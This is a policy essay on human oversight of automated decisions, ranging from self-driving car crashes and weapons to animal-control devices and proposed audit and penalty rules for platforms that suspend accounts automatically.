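On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
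|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier movements at each change |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an emergency but held off braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looked up |
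| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel |

Uber had added the one-second pause so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The car gave no alert when the pause began, because Uber relied on the operator to see the danger. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

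Uber had made this kind of failure likely. The operator had passed the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier and looked down for 26.5 seconds, with no consequences. Uber had cameras inside its cars, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. About five months before the crash, it had removed the second operator from each car. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking during tests, although that system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. People's attention fades when they monitor a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB concluded that humans are "very poor at this task".

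Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She resembles the people Elish calls moral crumple zones, although she neglected her job far more plainly than the pilots of Flight 447 did.

### Why companies removed the monitor

A monitor has even less to do in a safer car. Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company, reports 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million driverless miles. A monitor who covered 40,000 miles a year would wait about 37 years for one, and might be unable to prevent it because another driver caused it.

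Waymo instead relies on people who work before the trip or outside the car. Before releasing new software, the company assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that the car is safe enough to drive alone. On the road, the car can request information from remote staff about a confusing situation. As with Leila's loan, the weakness is that the software controls when people are consulted, so staff may never learn of a mistake that the software makes with high confidence.

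In San Francisco in October 2023, a vehicle hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have got out to look for her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later closed the taxi service.

A regulator can suspend permits only if it requires them. Arizona had no safety-focused approval process for test cars when Herzberg died, and the NTSB urged it to create one. A company can also stop a whole service on its own. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*.

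When a vehicle has no driver, anyone it injures needs somebody else to hold responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once fully in force, will make an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. It also protects a person in the driver's seat from most prosecutions over the car's driving. This seems fairer than blaming that person for failing to monitor the car, a task that people do badly.

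### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed crash rates come from Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who studied 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had. They also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Using the same methods, Waymo now reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

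Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at an institute funded by US insurers, reached a similar result for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*. They read companies' descriptions of each crash and counted those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. This excluded the many tiny scrapes that driverless companies had to report but human drivers usually don't. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also reports substantial reductions in insurance claims.

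The injury figures slightly overstate the cars' safety, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside to hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage over careful, sober drivers may be smaller. Results for a single city can be unreliable too. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven few miles there.

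Nobody can yet say whether driverless cars reduce deaths. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in roughly six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars were involved in only about three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the answers differ

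The main question about driverless cars is how often they fail, for example by killing a pedestrian. When a weapon kills its target, it has done what its user wanted, so even if weapons become more accurate, somebody must still decide whether the intended deaths are justified and be accountable for them.

The time available to make a decision also matters. A driver may have two seconds to brake, while a commander planning a strike often has hours. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second hits a ship 20 seconds after being detected six kilometres away, so navies have used automatic guns for missile defence for decades. These guns fire at objects, in a small area and for a short time, and their crews can switch them off. The ICRC's proposals would restrict them rather than ban them. Supervision can still fail. In 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a British jet that their system had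 classified as a missile, killing both people aboard.

Armies would also struggle to produce safety figures like Waymo's. Enemies change their tactics and disguise themselves, and often nobody establishes afterwards how many of the dead were fighters. An army could have a system mark targets without firing, then compare its choices with what investigators later learned. Until an army publishes results like that, Arkin's claim that machines would spare more civilians is mostly unproven.

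Consent distinguishes driverless cars from weapons less clearly. A taxi passenger accepts some risk by getting in, but Herzberg never agreed to take part in Uber's test. Pedestrians have a say only through the officials who regulate the cars, though they benefit if the cars crash less. Civilians beneath the rifle patrol usually cannot vote in the country that launched it, and they benefit only if it replaces something more dangerous.

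A person should choose the target whenever an army attacks people, even if software guides the weapon to it. A driverless car doesn't need a person to monitor it if regulators have approved it and its crash record is good. But regulators should make companies publish their mileage as a condition of the permit. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash.

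## Decisions about animals

The Felixer, a solar-powered box used in the Australian desert, selects feral cats and poisons them without human approval. The talks in Geneva about weapons aimed at people don't cover it because its targets are animals. Farmers also use software to identify sick cows and to keep herds inside areas that have no fences. The animals didn't consent to any of these systems and can't appeal the decisions, so people have to find the mistakes themselves.

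### Cameras that look for lame cows

*Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* links lameness to chronic pain and reports that estimates often put its prevalence in commercial dairy herds at 20–30%. The Belfast company CattleEye uses a cheap surveillance camera above the passage where cows leave the milking parlour, according to *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system*. The system needs at least two seconds of video of each cow, which the company's servers process. A prototype in *Deep learning pose estimation for multi-cattle lameness detection* tracks points on each cow's back and head, and grades her mobility from good to severely impaired. The farmer can then examine her feet, call a vet or send her to slaughter.

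Error rates differ widely between systems. The table applies figures collected in *Supporting the Development and Adoption of Automatic Lameness Detection Systems* to an invented herd of 200 cows, 50 of them lame.

| System | Lame cows flagged | Lame cows missed | Sound cows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker walk-over device | 17 | 33 | 16 |
| Cameras (middle of the range) | 25 | 25 | 12 |
| Better walk-over device | 44 | 6 | 20 |
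| Sensors attached to the cow | 45 | 5 | 12 |

These systems are fairly old. The pose-estimation prototype detected lameness with 98% accuracy, but its developers still had to test it on other farms.

Lameness is so common that most flags are right, unlike the fraud flags at Ana's platform. The cows that the software misses are the bigger worry, because they may stay in pain for weeks. If somebody examines each flagged cow, a sound cow flagged by mistake only spends a few minutes with her foot in the air. If the farmer uses the same flag to choose cows for slaughter, she could be killed. A sensitive cut-off therefore makes sense for choosing which cows to examine, but a person should always look at the hoof before sending a cow to slaughter for lameness.

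### Fences without wire

With a virtual fence, the farmer draws a boundary in an app and each cow wears a collar that tracks her position by GPS. As she nears the line, the collar makes a sound. If she doesn't stop or turn away, it gives her an electric shock, which *Animal Welfare Implications of Digital Tools for Monitoring and Management* calls "painful but harmless".

Cows learn to respond to a GPS collar's warnings by getting shocked. *Stakeholder Challenges and Opportunities of GPS Shock Collars* reports that every animal in the cattle trials it reviewed received at least one shock, whereas some cattle learn to respect a visible electric fence by watching others. In one four-week trial, 28% of warnings ended in a shock. In another, with dairy cows on frequently changing pasture, 40% did, and cows received an average of 1 to 6.5 shocks a day.

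The argument for the collars is that cows receive fewer shocks over time. *Is Virtual Fencing an Effective Way of Enclosing Cattle?* found that both warnings and shocks fell quickly as cows learned, and predicts little long-term harm. *Virtual Fencing Is Comparable to Electric Tape Fencing* also supports the technology. But critics point out that a trial comparing virtual and electric fences used simple rectangular paddocks with a single virtual line, which is much easier for cows to learn than a moving boundary on all sides.

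A flock's average can also hide the animals that don't learn. In *Developing an Ethically Acceptable Virtual Fencing System for Sheep*, 10 of the 15 sheep that approached a trough turned back at the sound alone after five encounters, but the other five didn't. A farmer who looks only at the average could easily miss a sheep that gets shocked every day.

A person can't approve each shock from a virtual fence collar, because the shock has to follow the warning sound almost immediately for the animal to connect the two. A person can still choose the boundary, check the herd and remove the collar from an animal that isn't learning. The boundary matters most, because if a farmer moves it remotely and leaves the water trough on the wrong side, the herd could go thirsty even if every collar works. Collar makers could help by alerting the farmer when an animal's shocks exceed a daily limit, and by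 switching off that collar's shocks until she has checked the animal.

### A box that poisons cats

The Felixer squirts poison gel onto a passing cat, which swallows it while grooming. *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes how the early version recognised a cat. The animal had to break two laser beams at cat height at the same time, without breaking a higher beam that detected taller animals or a lower one that detected animals with bellies closer to the ground. The software also checked the animal's speed and angle. Newer models add a camera with AI.

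The longest field trial of the Felixer lasted 30 months in a national park in New South Wales. Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024), in *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, report that the device was 99.93% accurate at sparing non-targets. This figure makes the device look better than it is, because it counts 2,389 vehicles and more than 5,000 mice and other small rodents, which are hard to mistake for a cat. Of the device's 304 shots, 11 (about one in 28) were at non-targets: nine kangaroos, a bilby (a rabbit-sized marsupial) and a tumbleweed.

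The setting made a large difference.

| Setting | Cat passes that drew a shot | Kangaroo passes that drew a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20–23% | 0.41% |
| Standard | 40–43% | 2.25% |
| AI camera | 44% | None |

The AI model didn't fire at any wrong target in 601 nights. This could be luck, because the older models fired at a wrong target only about once every 430 nights.

The shots fired at the wrong animals probably killed none of them. The poison, known as 1080, comes from native plants, and many Australian animals tolerate it well. Pedler and colleagues calculate that a female red kangaroo would need to swallow about ten doses to have a 50% chance of dying.

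The cats usually take hours to die. Four that the researchers tracked by satellite stopped moving after an average of 3.4 hours. Read and colleagues, who designed the device, say that the poison 1080 drains energy without apparent pain. They saw no outward distress in two cats they filmed in a pen, but two cats are too few to establish whether the death is painless.

The main alternative to the Felixer is often poisoned meat, which any animal can take. In a study at the same park, birds took 57.5% of the baits laid for foxes and wild dogs, and the foxes and dogs took none. The Felixer is an improvement on this for most wildlife.

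The Felixer is not safe everywhere, though. In *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version in Tasmania with the poison disabled. It would have fired at Tasmanian devils in 23% of 528 passes, but it almost never misidentified quolls, which are smaller native predators, as cats.

The Felixer also cannot determine whether a cat has an owner. Read and colleagues protected pets by keeping the devices at least 5 km from any home. Owners can now fit a pet with a Bluetooth tag that deactivates the Felixer, according to Feral Cat and Fox's *Feral cat management tool*. The tag system does not protect a stray that somebody feeds or a pet that has lost its tag.

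People do most of their work before the device first fires. The New South Wales EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* requires training and a risk assessment of the site. Users must also put up signs and give 72 hours' notice to landholders within a kilometre. An individual who breaks the order faces a fine of up to A$60,000. Guidance from Feral Cat and Fox also requires the device to take photographs without poison for at least two weeks, and forbids arming it if it identifies more than 0.5% of "off-target species" as targets.

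That test is a good idea, but its wording doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each species or to all species combined. Suppose 10,000 mice and 100 devils walk past a Felixer, and it would have shot 23 of the devils. The combined error rate is 0.23%, so the device would pass the test. The limit should apply separately to each vulnerable species.

Near homes, or where rare animals resemble the target species, a trap that holds an animal alive until a person checks it would be better than one that kills automatically. Bush Heritage Australia describes a net that uses AI to recognise and catch a feral cat, then alerts a person. Someone has to reach the cat quickly, which costs money in remote country, but a pet caught by mistake can be returned to its home.

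### Robots for killing starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish are native to the Great Barrier Reef, but in large outbreaks they eat much of the coral. Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built two underwater robots, COTSbot and RangerBot, to find the starfish with cameras and inject them with bile salts. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* gives a detection accuracy of 99.4%. It doesn't say how many of the errors were missed starfish and how many were other animals or coral mistaken for starfish, so the figure doesn't show how often the robot would inject the wrong thing.

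According to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*, researchers in early tests watched through COTSbot's cameras and approved each injection, then let the robot work alone while they monitored it. But Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, could find no video of either robot injecting a starfish. Dunn works for a company that makes a rival drone, so she has a reason to be sceptical, but the robots haven't replaced divers. According to the Reef Authority's *Crown of thorns starfish control program*, divers still kill starfish by hand, and in 2025–26 they killed 64,879 in 17,528 hours underwater, fewer than four an hour.

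Approving each injection would be much easier than approving each shock from a collar, because a starfish barely moves. Dunn quotes a design target of more than 200 injections in eight hours. At ten seconds each, approving 200 would take an operator about 33 minutes, so the operator's time is no great obstacle. COTSbot works without a cable, though, so it would need some other link to the surface. A person also has to decide when to stop, because the Reef Authority aims to reduce the starfish to numbers the coral can withstand, not to eliminate them.

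### What the law already requires

The GDPR protects only people, and the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses contains no decisions about animals. If a farm used software to score a milker's speed and a cow's gait, these laws could protect the milker, but any protection for the cow would have to come from farming law.

The main European rule is *Council Directive 98/58/EC* (Council of the European Union, 1998), which covers farm animals. It requires farms to have enough competent staff, inspect animals at least once a day if their welfare depends on frequent human attention, and care for sick animals without delay. Farms must also check automatic equipment daily if it is essential to the animals' health, and fix any defect immediately or otherwise protect the animals. If animals depend on artificial ventilation, the farm must have a backup and an alarm.

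These duties suit automation rather well, because they require someone to check both the machine and the animals. A working collar can still keep cows from water, and somebody who sees the herd each day should notice. But the directive dates from 1998 and doesn't say whether a camera can carry out the inspection. A farm could argue that its sensors mean the animals no longer depend on frequent human attention. It would then only have to inspect them often enough "to avoid any suffering". Legislators should require a person to do the daily inspection, even if the farm also uses sensors.

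The directive doesn't deal specifically with virtual fences. The European Parliament's *Protection of animals kept for farming purposes* notes that governments may set stricter rules. Germany's animal welfare law, for example, bans devices whose electric current considerably restricts an animal's movement and causes it significant pain, unless another rule permits them. Whether the ban covers a collar depends partly on how strong its shocks are.

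The Council of the European Union also excluded wild animals and all invertebrates from the directive, so the directive would not protect a feral cat or a starfish even in Europe.

### Should oversight follow suffering?

The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Tse Yip Fai think AI ethics has overlooked animals. Their 2023 paper, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found no discussion of animals in 77 university courses. Seven of more than 200 papers and books discussed animals. Of 72 statements of AI principles, only the Serbian government's did. The welfare of conscious machines came up far more often, though such machines may not exist.

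Their case rests on the claim that animals matter morally because they are sentient. If people check automated decisions partly to prevent suffering, the checks should depend on whether the subject can suffer, and a lame cow plainly can. On this view, a cat deserves more protection than a starfish, which has no brain and may well feel nothing. The directive's restriction to vertebrates is harder to defend, because it also excludes octopuses, which many scientists believe feel pain.

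Less human involvement can sometimes reduce animal suffering. Farmers usually discover lameness only once it is advanced, according to *Precision Technologies to Address Dairy Cattle Welfare*, and a cow can then take weeks to recover. A camera that monitors every cow daily could detect lameness earlier and spare many of them pain. Requiring a farmer to assess each cow by eye before the software may flag her would bring back the delay.

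The benefit depends on what happens after the camera flags a cow. *Lameness Detection in Dairy Cows* says that many farmers don't know how many of their cows are lame, and often lack time to treat those they do notice. Software helps only with the first problem. In the invented herd, the camera flags 37 cows. Examining them at 20 minutes each would take more than 12 hours, and a farm that had cut its staff because it bought the camera might never find the time.

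### Which reasons for a human decision remain

The risk of error is as much a reason for human review of decisions about animals as of decisions about people, provided the reviewer adds something. A farmer who watches the same video as the software may well do worse than it, but one who lifts the animal's hoof has new evidence. Human review is also needed to catch facts that the rule left out. A cow may keep crossing a virtual line because her calf is on the other side, and since she can't explain this, somebody has to go and look.

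Somebody should also be accountable for the harm and explain it to owners and the public. An organisation can do this without approving each shot. New South Wales, for example, sets duties and fines for the people who use the Felixer.

Respect is a much weaker reason to require a human decision about an animal than about a person. A cat can't tell whether a person or a sensor triggered its death, and it gains more from dying quickly than from a human's attention. An animal also can't contest the decision. Owners can complain if a pet is poisoned, but nobody does so for a wild Tasmanian devil. Regulators therefore can't rely on appeals to reveal mistakes, and should require tests before use and independent checks of a random sample of photographs and collar records afterwards.

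Slowness may become more important as a restraint on killing. For now, the Felixer hasn't made killing cats much cheaper: Pedler and colleagues put its cost at A$274–597 per cat it fired at, compared with A$299–571 per cat for a professional shooter. But the device works all year, and mass production could lower its price. New South Wales already requires users to notify neighbours again every six months, and limits a landholder's permission for a contractor to 12 months. Regulators could also make permits for automatic killing expire, so that someone has to review what the machines have killed before deciding whether to continue.

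## Writing and enforcing limits for large technology companies

Before people arm a Felixer, they must run it for two weeks without poison and check what it would have shot. Hardly any law requires an organisation to test its human reviewers in the same way. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government software, from statutes to risk-score manuals, and found none that required a trial of people and software together before launch.

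Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word precisely. Green thinks all three approaches fail because they depend on oversight that people can't reliably provide. The promise of oversight also lets managers credit the software for its successes and blame staff for its failures. After Robert Williams's arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the face recognition system was wrong 96% of the time.

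Green would make an agency justify the software before using it. The agency would have to explain why the law shouldn't ban the use, how much judgment the decision needs and how reliable the software is. It would then have to show by experiment that people can catch the software's mistakes, first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the staff who will do the job. Until an agency produces this evidence, Green would assume that its human oversight doesn't work. Finally, the agency would publish the results and seek public approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

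That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but the test is one-sided. If the evidence is missing, Green would usually have people decide alone, and nobody has to show that they decide well. Many bail judges would probably fail such a test. A fairer rule would compare the new system, including its reviewers, with whatever it replaces.

### From public agencies to companies

Green's article is about governments, but Green notes that much of the analysis also applies elsewhere. The evidence about reviewers does, because working for a company instead of a government doesn't make people better at spotting mistakes.

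Public approval is harder to apply to large technology companies. No council could vote on every change to a spam filter that a company updates each week, and publishing the details of a fraud detector would help fraudsters. A company could instead give the full evidence to a regulator, publish a summary, and consult the people affected. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. Users of a social network rarely have representatives, so a regulator would have to represent them.

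A small online shop should be free to ban anyone it likes, since its customers can shop elsewhere. A courier who gets most of her income from one app has much less choice.

### Which companies and which decisions

The DSA reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. This threshold is fairly easy to check, but it is based on the number of users rather than the number of people who could lose their income. A delivery app with 5 million customers and 60,000 couriers would fall far below it, yet could cut off thousands of couriers a year. California's SB 947 covers employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), so a café with six staff has the same duties as Amazon.

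A threshold based on adverse decisions would be better than one based on customers. A company that suspends 50,000 accounts a year can afford a review team, however many customers it has. The law should count decisions across the whole corporate group, or a company could avoid the threshold by splitting itself up.

The limit also has to cover decisions that enforce a company's own terms, because a limit that applied only to removals of illegal content would miss nearly all moderation decisions. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

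Legislators can't predict every kind of decision that a company will automate, so they could require a public register. The California Legislature notes that state law already requires an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. A company's register should list types of decision, with monthly totals, because a database of every decision soon becomes too large for most people to use. An auditor should check the entries, since companies have a reason to say that their software only supports human decisions.

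The register should also state what humans do in each type of decision. Green's two questions, about judgment and reliability, help determine that role. The answers below are examples.

| Decision | Judgment needed | Software's reliability | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking copies of a known abuse image | Little | High | Supervision, plus appeal |
| Locking an account that seems hijacked | Little | Moderate | Review within days if the owner can't unlock it |
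| Closing a seller's account for fraud | Much | Moderate | Review before the closure becomes permanent |
| Deciding whether a worker had a good excuse | Much | Low | A person decides without a recommendation |

### Numbers that a company can't easily game

A law could require reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors, and limit how many correct decisions they overturn.

The test needs enough planted errors that a good team rarely fails by chance. Suppose the minimum is 70% and a team catches 75% of wrong decisions on average. With 100 planted errors, the team would fail about one test in ten through bad luck. With 400, it would fail about one in a hundred. Whether 70% is realistic depends on the task. The British mammogram readers caught only 39% of the cancers that their software missed, but a reviewer who can hear from the account holder has evidence that the software lacks.

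A stop rule, which makes a company switch off software that errs too often, is harder to write. The most obvious trigger, the share of appeals that succeed, is unreliable because companies decide most appeals themselves. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compared how often large platforms reversed their decisions after complaints in the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5%. A rule that stopped any system with a reversal rate above 40% would stop TikTok's but not YouTube's, although YouTube may just be less willing to admit mistakes. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered plainly unfounded. To avoid being stopped, a company could lower its reversal rate by rejecting more appeals or discouraging people from making them.

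Independent bodies that heard users' disputes in the same period reached very different results, ruling against the platform in 85.5% of their 7,770 decisions. Those cases were unusual, because users brought only about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. A stop rule should therefore use neither figure. An auditor should instead re-examine a random sample of decisions, whether or not anybody complained.

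### Proof, audits and data

An outsider can't check a decision without the evidence behind it. Page (2026) reports in *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* that platforms refused to give Appeals Centre Europe, one of these independent bodies, the evidence it needed to review account bans. Some rulings against the platforms may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than bad decisions.

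Placing the burden of proof on the company discourages it from withholding evidence. EU law already requires a platform to prove that a worker isn't an employee once the facts suggest that the platform directs and controls the worker (Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). A limit on automated decisions could likewise treat a decision as unreviewed unless the company can produce a record of the review.

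The DSA makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year, but the platforms choose the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator should choose the auditor while the company still pays. California has created a registry for AI auditors, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), and regulators could choose from a similar list. Researchers should also get anonymised data, because an auditor may test only what the law specifies.

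### A sample rule

The rule below combines these choices for user accounts. Its numbers are starting points, which a legislature should adjust after trials.

1. This rule binds any corporate group that suspends or closes more than 50,000 accounts a year in the country.
2. The company must publish a register of each type of suspension, the software's role in it and the monthly total.
3. Software may block an account at once. Within 72 hours, a person must examine the evidence and any reply from the account holder, then lift the block or give written reasons for keeping it. If an account is less than 30 days old and has earned no money, the company owes this review only on appeal.
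4. Twice a year, an auditor whom the regulator chooses must test the reviewers. They must catch at least 70% of wrong suspensions and lift no more than 5% of correct ones.
5. Every quarter, the auditor must re-examine 400 random suspensions of each type that remain in force. If more than 40 are wrong, the company must reopen that quarter's cases, and a person must approve every new suspension of that type beforehand until the company has fixed the cause.
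6. If the company can't prove that it carried out a required review, it owes the account holder €50 a day or their lost earnings, whichever is more. The holder may claim this in court.

Suppose a marketplace suspends 20,000 accounts a month, all by software, and reads only the appeals. Each review takes 20 minutes.

| Type of account | Suspended each month | What the rule changes | Files to review | Hours |
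|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts that look fake | 12,000 | Very little, because staff already read appeals | 240 | 80 |
| Accounts that look hijacked | 5,000 | Staff must review those whose owners can't quickly prove who they are | 1,000 | 333 |
| Established sellers suspected of fraud | 3,000 | Staff must review all of them within 72 hours | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The marketplace would need about ten full-time reviewers, compared with 48 if it reviewed all 20,000 suspensions. It would also have to keep records of each review, invite sellers to reply and publish the register.

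The audit makes it hard to meet the rule with a token review. Suppose 15% of suspensions of established sellers are wrong, and reviewers mistakenly lift 5% of the correct ones.

| | Reviewers catch 70% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions by the software | 450 | 450 |
| Wrong suspensions still in force after review | 135 | 360 |
| Share of remaining suspensions that are wrong | 5.3% | 12.9% |
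| Errors expected in the auditor's sample of 400 | 21 | 52 |

The careful team would almost never exceed the limit of 40, while the careless one would exceed it about 95% of the time. A company that exceeds the limit has to leave suspected fraudsters' accounts active until a person reads their files, so it has a commercial reason to hire good reviewers.

Seventy-two hours without work is too long for couriers and drivers. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend them, so a European version of this rule couldn't let software do it even for a day.

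### What the companies would object to

Companies object most readily to the cost. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that SB 947 regulates "low-risk applications" and imposes compliance burdens. Losing a job isn't a low risk, though the complaint would be fair if the rule covered shift planners and spelling checkers. At €40 an hour, the marketplace would spend about €57,000 a month on reviews, or less than €3 per suspension. If each file took an hour instead of 20 minutes, the cost would triple, which still seems affordable for a company that suspends 240,000 accounts a year.

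Companies also argue that review slows their response to fraud. The sample rule lets them block an account immediately, so waiting for a review gives a thief no extra time. The harm comes from reviewers' mistakes. In the example, reviewers would reinstate 315 honest sellers each month, but also about 128 dishonest ones. The marketplace could limit the damage by holding reinstated sellers' payments for a few weeks. If a dishonest seller typically steals far more than an honest seller loses, the legislature should lower the 5% limit.

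The privacy objection is stronger for some accounts than for others. A reviewer who checks a seller's delivery records intrudes very little, but one who checks a ban for harassment may have to read private messages. The person who appeals can consent to this, but not on behalf of the people who wrote to them. Reviewers should see only the messages that the software flagged and enough context to understand them. Auditors can work on the company's own computers, with names removed, and take no copies. Some intrusion remains, but the software has already searched the same messages.

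Good evidence supports the objection that regulation favours the largest firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors a week after the GDPR took effect, and that the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Audits could also favour large firms because much of their cost is fixed. A €200,000 audit adds less than €1 to the cost of each suspension at the marketplace, but €200 at a rival that suspends 1,000 accounts a year. This is why the sample rule has a threshold. Smaller companies should still have to answer appeals, which cost them roughly in proportion to their size.

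### Fines by turnover and fines by violation

The Dutch regulator based Uber's fine of almost €825 million on the company's turnover. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the law allowed up to 4%, or roughly €1.78 billion. SB 947 instead sets a penalty of $500 per violation. Under that law, if Uber had illegally removed 126 drivers, it would have owed $63,000, about as much as it takes in every 40 seconds.

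A fixed penalty can still work when violations are numerous. Reviewing one file costs the marketplace about $15, so a $500 penalty makes the review cheaper than skipping it if the chance of having to pay is above 3%. Skipping all 3,000 reviews of established sellers would cost $1.5 million a month in penalties. This works only if the law counts each person separately. California legislators amended SB 7, the forerunner of SB 947, to make its penalty a flat amount that no longer expressly applied to each violation, so a company could have argued that it owed the same for a thousand dismissals as for one.

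A fixed penalty for each missed review is easy to calculate and could be paid directly to the person affected. If a company never set up reviews or lied in its register, a fine based on its turnover is more suitable, because only a large sum will get its board's attention.

Large fines take years to collect, and Uber is still contesting three. PPC Land cites an analysis that found companies had overturned or were still challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. For example, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that courts often reduce or reverse the fines that regulators announce against large technology companies.

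Appeals are a necessary check on regulators and should remain available, but the stop rule should apply during an appeal unless a judge suspends it. That way, even if the company argues about money for six years, it can't keep suspending people unlawfully.

### Letting people enforce the limit themselves

Regulators have few staff and choose their cases. A right to sue lets workers and users act when a regulator doesn't, but legislators often remove it. They took it out of SB 7 along with the worker's right to appeal, and the final version of SB 947 doesn't have it either.

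A courier who loses €300 won't hire a lawyer, so an individual right to sue achieves little without group claims or fixed compensation. Companies fear that lawyers would bring thousands of claims over trivial paperwork. The sample rule reduces that risk by limiting compensation to cases where the company can't show that it did a required review, which should be quick to check in its own records.

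The DSA's independent dispute bodies are a cheaper alternative to court. In the first half of 2025, they overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. But platforms don't have to obey their rulings, and few users reach these bodies. People also need to know their rights, but in a Dutch survey reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

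Governments can cause delays too. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the Platform Work Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine the others, but the process is slow. Human Rights Watch notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a different directive, and by late November Germany hadn't published a draft law to implement this one.

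### Washington against the states

An American state that writes such a limit may have to defend it against the federal government. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws officials considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and California has continued to pass new AI laws.

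A state can make its limit harder to attack by writing it as employment or consumer law that covers fixed rules as well as machine learning. The House's ban would have exempted some laws that treated AI and comparable systems alike. Covering both is also better policy, since the harm in Robodebt came from simple arithmetic.

Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, because fifty state definitions of "primarily relies" would be expensive to follow and would help few workers. But a federal law that cancelled state limits without replacing them would leave Dev, the warehouse packer, with less protection than he will have in July. Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states exceed it.

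The United States is also putting pressure on Europe. Reuters reports that Trump has criticised European fines on technology companies, and that in April a State Department official called the fines the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU.

### Promises by companies and governments

On 29 September 2026, the day before California's governor signed SB 947, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the agreement's four layers: internal controls on the companies' models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name As Trump Gets Tech Giants To Sign* points out that the agreement creates no legally enforceable system.

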